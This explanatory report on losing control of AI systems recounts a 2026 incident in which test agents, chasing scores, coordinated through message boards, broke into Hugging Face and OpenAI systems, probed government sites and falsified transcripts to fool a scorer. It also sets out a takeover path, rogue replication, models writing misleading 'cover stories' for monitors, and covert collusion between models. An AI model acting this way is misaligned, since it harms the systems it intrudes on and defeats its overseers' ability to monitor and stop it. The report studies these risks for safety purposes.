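At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an external process ended their runs but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

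### Who could see, decide and stop

| Dates in July | Who could see a problem | What people decided | Who could stop the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | OpenAI, after heavy traffic from agents caused an outage | To pause some tests, make repairs and start again | OpenAI |
| 8–10 | OpenAI, if anyone had checked the agents' messages or records | No known decision about the message board | OpenAI |
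| 11–13 | Hugging Face, through its security monitoring | To expel the intruders | Hugging Face on its own systems, OpenAI everywhere |
| 14–20 | Each company, for its own systems | To investigate separately, until they compared notes | OpenAI |

OpenAI could have ended the attack at any point, because the agents ran on computers it controlled, but it did not know the attack was happening. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening had failed at sensing.

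OpenAI had chances to notice this earlier. Agents had gained administrator access to the shared software on 26 June and were already using it to pass messages. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI worked on closing the route to that access and switched to a clean copy of the software, which erased the messages. The next agents were communicating again less than a day after the new tests began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a summary of the company's technical report, describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

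Hugging Face detected the intrusion but could not tell who was responsible. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company's monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, and the company then had AI agents reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models.

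OpenAI contacted Hugging Face without realising that its own agents were to blame. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered on 19 July that agents had attacked its internal systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same incident. In the week since the lockout, agents had broken further into OpenAI's own infrastructure, so Hugging Face's containment had not stopped them elsewhere.

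The larger decisions came later. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported on 28 July that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the attack had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI also concluded that its measures for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must work independently of one another. California, another party that could restrain the company, decided to sue it only four months after the attack.

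### What six days of investigation could establish

METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days over three visits. They studied the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). This was too much to read in the time available, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

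These assistants made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case an assistant failed to make clear that an agent had been acting maliciously and deceptively. METR found no instance of an assistant lying but was not confident that it would have detected one.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because the agents had tried to falsify the records of their actions to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful alterations. The alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

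OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July and so left out the later intrusions into its own systems. The agreed scope excluded how effective its safeguards were and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The main figures are still fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace nearly all of the messages they sampled to the agents that wrote them. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker, because it relies on AI assistants reading the agents' stated reasons.

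### How far the incident went towards a takeover

After the investigation, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal view that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. The older cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days on projects that outlasted the individual agents.

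Cotra's figure is her impression of a distance, not a measurement or a probability. She later clarified that she expected agents to be capable of a covert and lasting rogue deployment within about six months, not of taking over the world by then. In her scenario, agents first hide inside an AI company and compromise the systems meant to find them. The company keeps supplying computing power and building better models, which the hidden agents recruit. As staff hand over more of their work, the agents come to control the company and its future models. Governments and armed forces may depend on those models by then, which would give the agents a way to seize power by force.

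The July agents took these steps to get a passing score, not to take over, and they tried to hide them mainly from an automated scorer. Cotra argues that this should worry people, because the agents might have hidden their actions far better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Another interpretation is that OpenAI isolated the test machines poorly, and that disconnecting them from the internet and from each other would have prevented the incident.

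Both readings may be right. Better isolation would stop many attacks of this kind, but companies want agents to use the internet and work together on real projects. The hardest step in Cotra's path is the second, in which agents disable the systems that would find them and keep those systems disabled while people investigate. The July attack provides little evidence about that step, since OpenAI was not investigating the attack at the time.

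### Agents on other people's websites

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents took public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and data from the Census Bureau. The company found no access to accounts or private data. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the activity when it happened.

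*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, describes more than 200,000 requests by agents to a Department of Education site on 17 June, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. The agents seem to have been working on a test question about school counsellors and racial bullying in four states. The researchers also found failed attacks on Canada's national archives, apparently during a search for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, but they do not confidently attribute the attacks to OpenAI. They found no case in which agents reached information that was not already public.

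Much of the evidence came from a Portuguese web archive through which the agents had sent their requests, so an outside group could reconstruct the activity from public records. However, the group did not tell the Department of Education about the attempted hack until 100 days after it happened. The department then checked its systems and found no damage.

Small organisations had even less control. Agents had begun using a German programming wiki as a message board in May, and they kept posting after its administrator started deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The administrator could remove the messages but had no power over the agents. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* reports similar messages, in some respects closer to spam than to hacking, on more than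 ten other sites.

At least one intrusion into a government system went further than collecting public data. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It also admitted to a new intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it had announced new safeguards, so fixing the faults behind one incident had evidently not been enough to prevent another.

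These incidents probably did too little economic damage to reach the Bounded category of Stix and colleagues' scale. The scale is less helpful for judging how long people took to notice, which ranged from days at Hugging Face to months at the Department of Education.

### Models that companies have not released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said the strongest internal models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

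Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This is the most important claim for judging rogue deployments, because METR's assessment of opportunity in March relied heavily on monitors being able to read the models' reasoning. If the sources are right, that safeguard has already weakened.

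The companies did not publish the tests behind these claims, so outsiders can't tell how often the models escaped control or how realistic the conditions were. A model that defeated the safeguards in a test may not have defeated all those around it. However, the people making the claims have seen the models, and several were criticising their own employers.

Some employees propose using future models only internally. This would protect the public from misuse, but the rogue deployments that METR studied begin inside AI companies, where agents have the most computing power and the closest access to their successors. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

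### Agents that nobody can fully remove

A rogue deployment would be much harder to end if the agents no longer needed the company that made them. In 2024, METR explored this possibility in a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents obtain a copy of their own weights, earn or steal money, and use it to rent or buy computing power. They then run more copies of themselves in many places, disguised as ordinary customers. Authorities find and shut down some of the copies but can never be sure of removing them all.

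Suppose there are 1,000 such copies, and their number doubles every month. A police operation that removes 99% of them leaves ten, and those ten become 1,000 again in less than seven months. The authorities would have to repeat that result almost twice a year just to prevent long-term growth. In July, by contrast, OpenAI could have stopped all of its agents by shutting down its own machines.

Rogue replication requires several abilities. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides them into tasks such as opening a cloud computing account, passing an identity check, copying weights off a protected server and getting the copies to copy themselves. A model that fails at one of these might still replicate with human help, or after someone has leaked its weights.

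AI models have quickly become better at copying themselves onto other machines. In tests by the research group Palisade Research, their success rate at doing this without human help rose from 6% to 81% in a year, as Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. But the target machines had deliberately weak defences, and the experiment did not test whether the copies could pay their own running costs or avoid a search.

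The ability to replicate is also weak evidence that a model will do so unasked. In another experiment, researchers gave models realistic jobs in which making copies of themselves could be useful. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both managed to replicate in every trial, but only Qwen replicated excessively, which it did every time.

METR judged rogue replication unlikely for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in late 2025, and other models of its generation. Later models are considerably more capable, and the July agents showed several of the skills involved, such as finding credentials, using other people's computers and dividing up work. But they did not have to support themselves, because OpenAI paid for their computing power. When their budgets ran low, several passed their notes to other agents instead of trying to keep running.

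A company that hosts a model can cut off any agent that depends on it, wherever the agent is running. The agent could get around this by switching between suppliers or using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models have been less capable at long tasks, so the first agents that replicate themselves might depend on a few companies that could still stop them. This safeguard will weaken as open-weight models improve.

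The incidents of 2026 show that a leading AI company can lose control of hundreds of agents for days while remaining fully able to switch them off. How long such a lapse lasts depends mainly on how soon someone notices and works out whose agents they are. The incidents are a poor guide to whether people could end a deployment designed to persist, because these agents were pursuing test scores and left tens of thousands of messages behind. The incidents are also a biased sample, because a small group of agents that hid successfully, inside or outside a company, would not yet appear in anyone's records.

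## Many interacting AI agents with no one in charge

Nobody had asked the agents that attacked Hugging Face to do so. People can also lose control when every agent obeys its own operator, because control over the overall result is diffuse. If two shops each use an AI agent to set prices, both agents may follow their instructions, yet neither shop chooses the resulting price level.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

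*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures among interacting AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, their goals partly differ, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for any. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

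In one experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The American model learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the Indian model to the left. Although each followed its own rules correctly, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

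AI agents that share a resource can come into conflict over it. In GovSim, a 2024 test, groups of language models fish in a shared lake, graze a shared pasture or run factories that pollute the same environment. An agent that expects the others to overfish has little reason to limit its own catch. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested avoided ruining the resource in only 54% of runs.

To test whether AI models could collude secretly, researchers asked one model to hide a message for another in ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The models were following instructions, so the experiment shows that they could collude in secret but doesn't show whether they would choose to. But several safety methods rely on one AI system to check another, and these methods would be much less useful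 if the two systems could cooperate without people noticing.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. More capable models won't necessarily reduce conflict or collusion, because these arise from the agents' goals. The researchers also describe seven conditions that make failures more likely.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
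|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark for profit |
| Network effects | Errors spread and grow | After a model had rewritten news articles eight times, correct answers to questions about them fell from 96% to under 60% |
| Selection pressures | Users and developers keep whatever wins | Over simulated generations, Claude agents went on cooperating, while GPT-4 agents cooperated less and less |
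| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a loop | The 2010 flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't take back threats | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automatic nuclear retaliation |
| Emergent agency | A group can do what no member can | Separate chemistry tools might together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Attacks pass from agent to agent | One doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents |

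The evidence for these factors is uneven. The flash crash happened in real markets, while the chemistry example is hypothetical. Hammond and colleagues know of no case in which dangerous collective agency has emerged among advanced AI agents.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that some processes continue no matter which agent carries out each step. He compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people can take the lead without changing the destination. It may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade one person not to go.

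His main example is the "production web". Companies start using AI software that recommends business decisions, and managers find it can do nearly all their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities increasingly trade with each other, and one of them develops software that can improve the management software. Human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap.

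In this scenario, the companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need for audits. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because competition law requires evidence of harm to consumers, who are enjoying low prices. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

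Critch then varies the story. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich. Stricter countries then relax their rules or fall behind. Both versions end as the original does because competition still rewards whoever produces fastest. Aligning or shutting down one company isn't enough, since another can take its place. Critch wants researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure as well as on aligning individual systems.

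The different versions clarify Critch's claim, but they aren't evidence for it, because he chose the ending of each one. The last steps are also the hardest to reconcile with obedient AI. A system that served its shareholders would warn them that oxygen was running out and put resources into protecting the supply. Critch says the companies' real objectives are opaque and come from training that rewarded productive business practices, which sounds like ordinary misalignment.

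A defender of the story could reply that obedience is a matter of degree. Suppose a board, under the competitive pressure that Mowshowitz describes, tells its automated chief executive to stop asking for approval. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board might prefer that all companies slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. The AI obeys each order, and the boards still lose control of their companies' direction. This reply explains how oversight could weaken, but not why owners would let it continue until they ran out of air.

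### Who could still intervene

Owners, regulators and customers could all try to interrupt a process like this. Whether owners could do so depends partly on how much keeping people involved slows a company's growth. Suppose ten companies of equal size share a market, and nine of them stop waiting for human approval. If this makes each of the nine grow by 10% a year relative to the tenth, the tenth's market share falls from 10% to about 4% in ten years. If the advantage is only 1% a year, its share is still about 9%. Critch's argument is much stronger in the first case, though even there the cautious company survives for a decade.

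Regulators can restrain the companies only if they know what the companies are doing, have legal grounds to act, and can enforce their decisions without driving the industry abroad. In the production web, none of these conditions holds. Customers can restrain the companies only if they have another supplier and notice the harm, which low prices may hide. Intervention can also come too late. In Critch's version with automated banks, some people eventually ask their governments to shut the companies down, but this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

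Governments have stopped comparable processes before. No single chemical company could have saved the ozone layer by giving up the gases that damaged it, because its competitors would have sold them instead. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the gases for everyone. It helped that scientists could measure the damage, that fairly few companies made the gases, and that substitutes were becoming available. This supports Critch's view that changing the rules can work where removing one company would not.

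Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to Critch's concept, recommends studying market structure, including monopolies, unions and the risk that companies capture their regulators. This makes the argument easier to test, because researchers can compare markets where automated systems already compete.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Two sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to. Suppose each earns 10 a day at the competitive price and 15 a day if both charge more. A seller that undercuts the other earns 22 on the first day, but its rival then cuts prices too, and both earn 10 a day for the next three days. The seller earns 52 over the four days, but would have earned 60 by leaving its price alone. An algorithm could learn this from its profits without anyone telling it to collude.

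The economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues tested this idea in a simulated market in 2020. Simple learning algorithms repeatedly set prices and could communicate only through those prices. They learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them, before gradually returning to the higher price. On average, two sellers earned about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over full competition, and four sellers earned 56%. But the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour, and real markets change much faster.

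Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Stations did not announce their use of it, so Stephanie Assad and her colleagues looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. According to the 2020 figures that Hammond and colleagues report, adoption raised profit margins by 9% at stations with local competitors, and by 28% in areas with exactly two stations. In the two-station areas, margins rose only when both stations had adopted the software, and the increase took about a year to begin.

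This pattern is hard to explain if the software only predicted demand better, because a station should then have gained from adopting it alone. The delay also suggests that the algorithms were learning from each other. But the researchers could not see the software's rules and had to infer which stations used it. Two stations might also have bought it from the same supplier, and the shared design could have kept prices high.

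Drivers paid more for fuel, which could have happened without any station owner planning it. Owners could have overruled the pricing software, but they had no reason to because they were making more money. Regulators would have had to intervene, but competition law usually targets agreements between companies. Hammond and colleagues warn that existing laws may not cover collusion without such an agreement.

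### Experiments with language-model agents

Language models can negotiate in words, which makes open collusion easier. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents set prices for identical goods over many rounds and could send each other messages. In one simulation, three agents first tried different prices. Later, one would try a higher price and the others would follow, so the market price rose step by step. In another, the agents agreed at the start to fix prices.

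AI sellers in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) undercut each other until they were charging less than their goods cost. The paper contrasts this with Vending-Bench Arena, a competition between AI-run businesses in which leading models formed price cartels. An operator therefore can't easily predict from one market how its agent will behave in another.

*Agent Bazaar* tries to solve the problem at the level of individual agents, by training them with a score that reflects the health of the whole market. Critch's argument suggests that a company might not want to use such an agent if its competitors' agents earned more by ignoring the rest of the market. A regulator could require every company to use one, but would then need a way to check that they did.

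Collusion may also depend on how similar the agents are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tests five kinds of difference between agents in markets that run for 1,000 periods, with only ten runs per condition because each run takes 48 to 72 hours of computing. The researchers ask whether companies might choose similar pricing systems to make coordination easier. They don't try to determine whether the models work out how to coordinate or repeat strategies from their training data, since customers would pay the higher price either way.

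Similar agents are also worse at checking each other's work. Suppose five reviewers each miss one error in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same error about 0.03% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 20%. *Scaling sameness*, by the Australian research group Gradient Institute, points out that a shared failure can look like genuine agreement. A human supervisor would see five confident approvals and no sign of a problem.

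### The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. Investors were already nervous about European debt when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official investigation.

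The fund's algorithm was programmed to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold contracts for long, so they soon began selling them, often to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's algorithm sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary on the official findings, identifies this loop as the source of the crash.

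A simplified model shows how strong the loop could become. Let *B* be the volume per minute from everyone else's ordinary trading, and suppose that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *m* more times. The volume *V* in minute *t* is then

*V*ₜ = *B* + 0.09(1 + *m*)*V*ₜ₋₁

With no resale, volume settles at about 1.1*B*. With five resales per contract, it settles at about 2.2*B*, so the algorithm sells twice as fast. With eleven, volume keeps growing until the algorithm has nothing left to sell or someone stops it. The real loop was more complicated, because traders also reacted to prices and left the market.

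The E-mini fell by about 5% in 13 minutes. Computer systems that normally offered to buy and sell individual shares then paused automatically, and many of the firms running them reduced their offers or withdrew. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Over 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier.

### Tracing the crash through its control structure

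In safety engineering, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works. Analysts using its analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), first name the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then map who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Finally, they look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and ask why a controller might take them.

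*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies this method to simple AI control systems and leaves systems with many agents, or no single controller, for later work. The flash crash had no single controller, but the method still helps explain it. The loss was investors trading at absurd prices, and the dangerous state was sell orders arriving faster than buyers would accept them.

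| Controller | Instruction or action | Information it used | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund | Told its algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts | Its need to protect itself against falling shares | A price or time limit that would have slowed the sale |
| Selling algorithm | Sold at 9% of recent volume | Trading volume | Price, and whether buyers had absorbed earlier orders |
| High-frequency traders | Bought contracts, then quickly resold them | Prices and their own holdings | How much the fund still had to sell |
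| Firms trading individual shares | Paused, then often withdrew | Sudden price falls | Whether the cause was real news, bad data or a large order |
| Futures exchange | Paused E-mini trading for five seconds | Orders that would push the price too far | Control over trading in individual shares |
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Did not halt trading | The fall in the overall market | A way to respond to extreme prices in single shares |

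The selling algorithm carried out its instruction correctly. In STPA's terms, the flaw was in its model of the market, which was built on the assumption that high volume meant buyers could absorb more. That is often reasonable, but on 6 May much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The firms' automatic pauses also worked as intended, each protecting its own firm, but together they left almost no one to buy.

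The high-frequency traders did not suddenly change their behaviour either. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the traders' activity on 6 May with the previous three days and found the same relationship between prices and the contracts the traders held. High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 the fund wanted to sell. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling as buyers disappeared.

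Chilton (2010), one of the regulators, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". That describes the sequence fairly, but it may excuse the fund too easily. The fund had earlier made a sale of similar size using human traders and algorithms that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the sale took 20 minutes. A price limit in one algorithm might have prevented the crash, even though that algorithm did not malfunction.

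The five-second pause stopped the fall in the E-mini. Buyers returned, and most shares were back to sensible prices by about 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators introduced five-minute trading pauses for any individual share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

These remedies worked because the futures exchange could see every E-mini order and halt trading, and because a short pause did little harm. The German petrol market had no such exchange between the stations and their customers, and prices there rose slowly without setting off any alarm. A production web would be even harder to pause, since people can wait five seconds to sell a contract but can't go months without food and electricity.

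## Disputes between AI companies and governments over who decides

Several parties often each have some right to decide what a large AI model does, which makes control over it difficult to settle. One company trains the model, others run it and build it into software, a customer gives it work, and a state makes the law for all of them. In 2026 the American government and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, went to court over who should make the final decision about military uses.

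### Who holds which means of control

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version called Claude Gov. The lawsuit made both sides explain how this use works in practice. As a result, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is an unusually clear record of what a developer can and can't do once a customer has its model.

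| Party | Means of control | What it can block | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, its own copy of the weights, usage rules in contracts | The supply of its next model | See the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a copy already in use there |
| Cloud provider | Computing power, security tests before deployment | A model that fails its tests | Retrain the model or choose its tasks |
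| Integrator | Software that connects the model to data and tools | Uses that its software doesn't support | Change the model itself |
| Customer | Prompts, its own tests, the decision to act on an answer | Any use by its own staff | Train a replacement |
| State | Contracts, procurement law, courts, powers of compulsion | A supplier's access to government work | Obtain a good model quickly if the developers refuse |

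Anthropic has much more control over its ordinary commercial model than over Claude Gov. Safeguards on the commercial model can detect harmful requests as they arrive and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, found that Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. On Claude Gov, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The company's rules for military users were therefore contractual promises, and it had no technical means to enforce them and no direct way to check whether users kept them.

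Each party can refuse at some point, but none can force all the others to agree. The department can give Claude any task today, but a deployed model doesn't change, and only Anthropic can supply a better version. Anthropic can withhold that version but can't control the copy it has already delivered. Its bargaining power therefore comes mostly from the department's need for the next version.

The department also appears in the table twice, as a customer that buys software and as part of a state that can ban a supplier or compel it to work. Much of the dispute was about whether the department could use those state powers to win an argument it was having as a customer.

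### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

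Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. If the company still refused after three days, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

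Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the department and other heavy users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the four-page memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "I think we are very close here".

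The government could ban Anthropic quickly, but it still needed Claude for the six months while it looked for a replacement, and it ordered a company it described as untrustworthy to keep supplying the armed forces. By April, according to news reports cited in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### Two laws, two courts

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two places on 9 March.

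| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First decision | Suspended the government's measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in California said that if the government disliked Anthropic's terms, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). In August she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. She accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, but thought the public ban and the boycott went well beyond a customer's decision to buy elsewhere, so the government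 had to justify them as acts of a state.

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic then provided evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and the government did not rebut it. Instead, the government argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin pointed out that the department and its cloud providers test every new model before anyone uses it in operations.

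Two of the three judges in Washington were less reassured by testing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas said at the same hearing that AI would be totally different in three months, so it hardly mattered whether the current version was safe. Both later ruled for the government, concluding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in continued use of Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The third judge, Karen Henderson, who had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" in May, dissented.

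Rao and Katsas had a point about testing, because a developer could train a model to have secret loyalties that ordinary tests would miss. But this risk applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models of its kind. The remaining issue was distrust of the company. A supplier planning sabotage would have had little reason to announce its objections beforehand, though a department at war doesn't need proof of sabotage to prefer another supplier.

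Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. For now, the Washington ruling lets the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. The California ruling went against Hegseth's wider boycott and the orders under which eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had stopped using Anthropic's products.

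### The case for each side

Trump and Hegseth argued that the choice belongs to the elected commander-in-chief and the people he appoints, and that no technology executive should have a veto over the armed forces. Thayer (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that a supplier shouldn't become essential to military operations and then reserve control over lawful uses, because commanders can't base their plans on software whose owner might object.

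As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander facing an attack might not have time to call, and the company would know less about the situation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

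Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued more narrowly that a developer knows how its model tends to fail and should be free to refuse to sell it for work the developer considers unsafe. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic also argued, in its request for a rehearing, that the Washington ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive.

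Neither arrangement gives the public much control. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit if the law predates the technology and the department's own lawyers decide what it allows. A company's contract is also weak, since voters can't remove Amodei, he could change the terms next year, and Anthropic had no way to see whether the department was keeping to them. Congress could settle the rules on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance by passing a law. It would bind every supplier and every future Secretary, and commanders wouldn't need to consult a company about those uses.

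### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

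Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the strike. In June, Amodei said that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in it, and that a human makes the final decision on a strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The military also says that humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

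Amodei's answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts to Claude Gov. To explain the strike, an investigator would need to know what the officers asked, what data the software passed to the model, what the model returned, and whether anyone checked it. Anthropic could help interpret an odd answer if shown one, and Palantir could explain how its software handled the data. Only the department can combine all this information, and it also has the most to lose from the findings.

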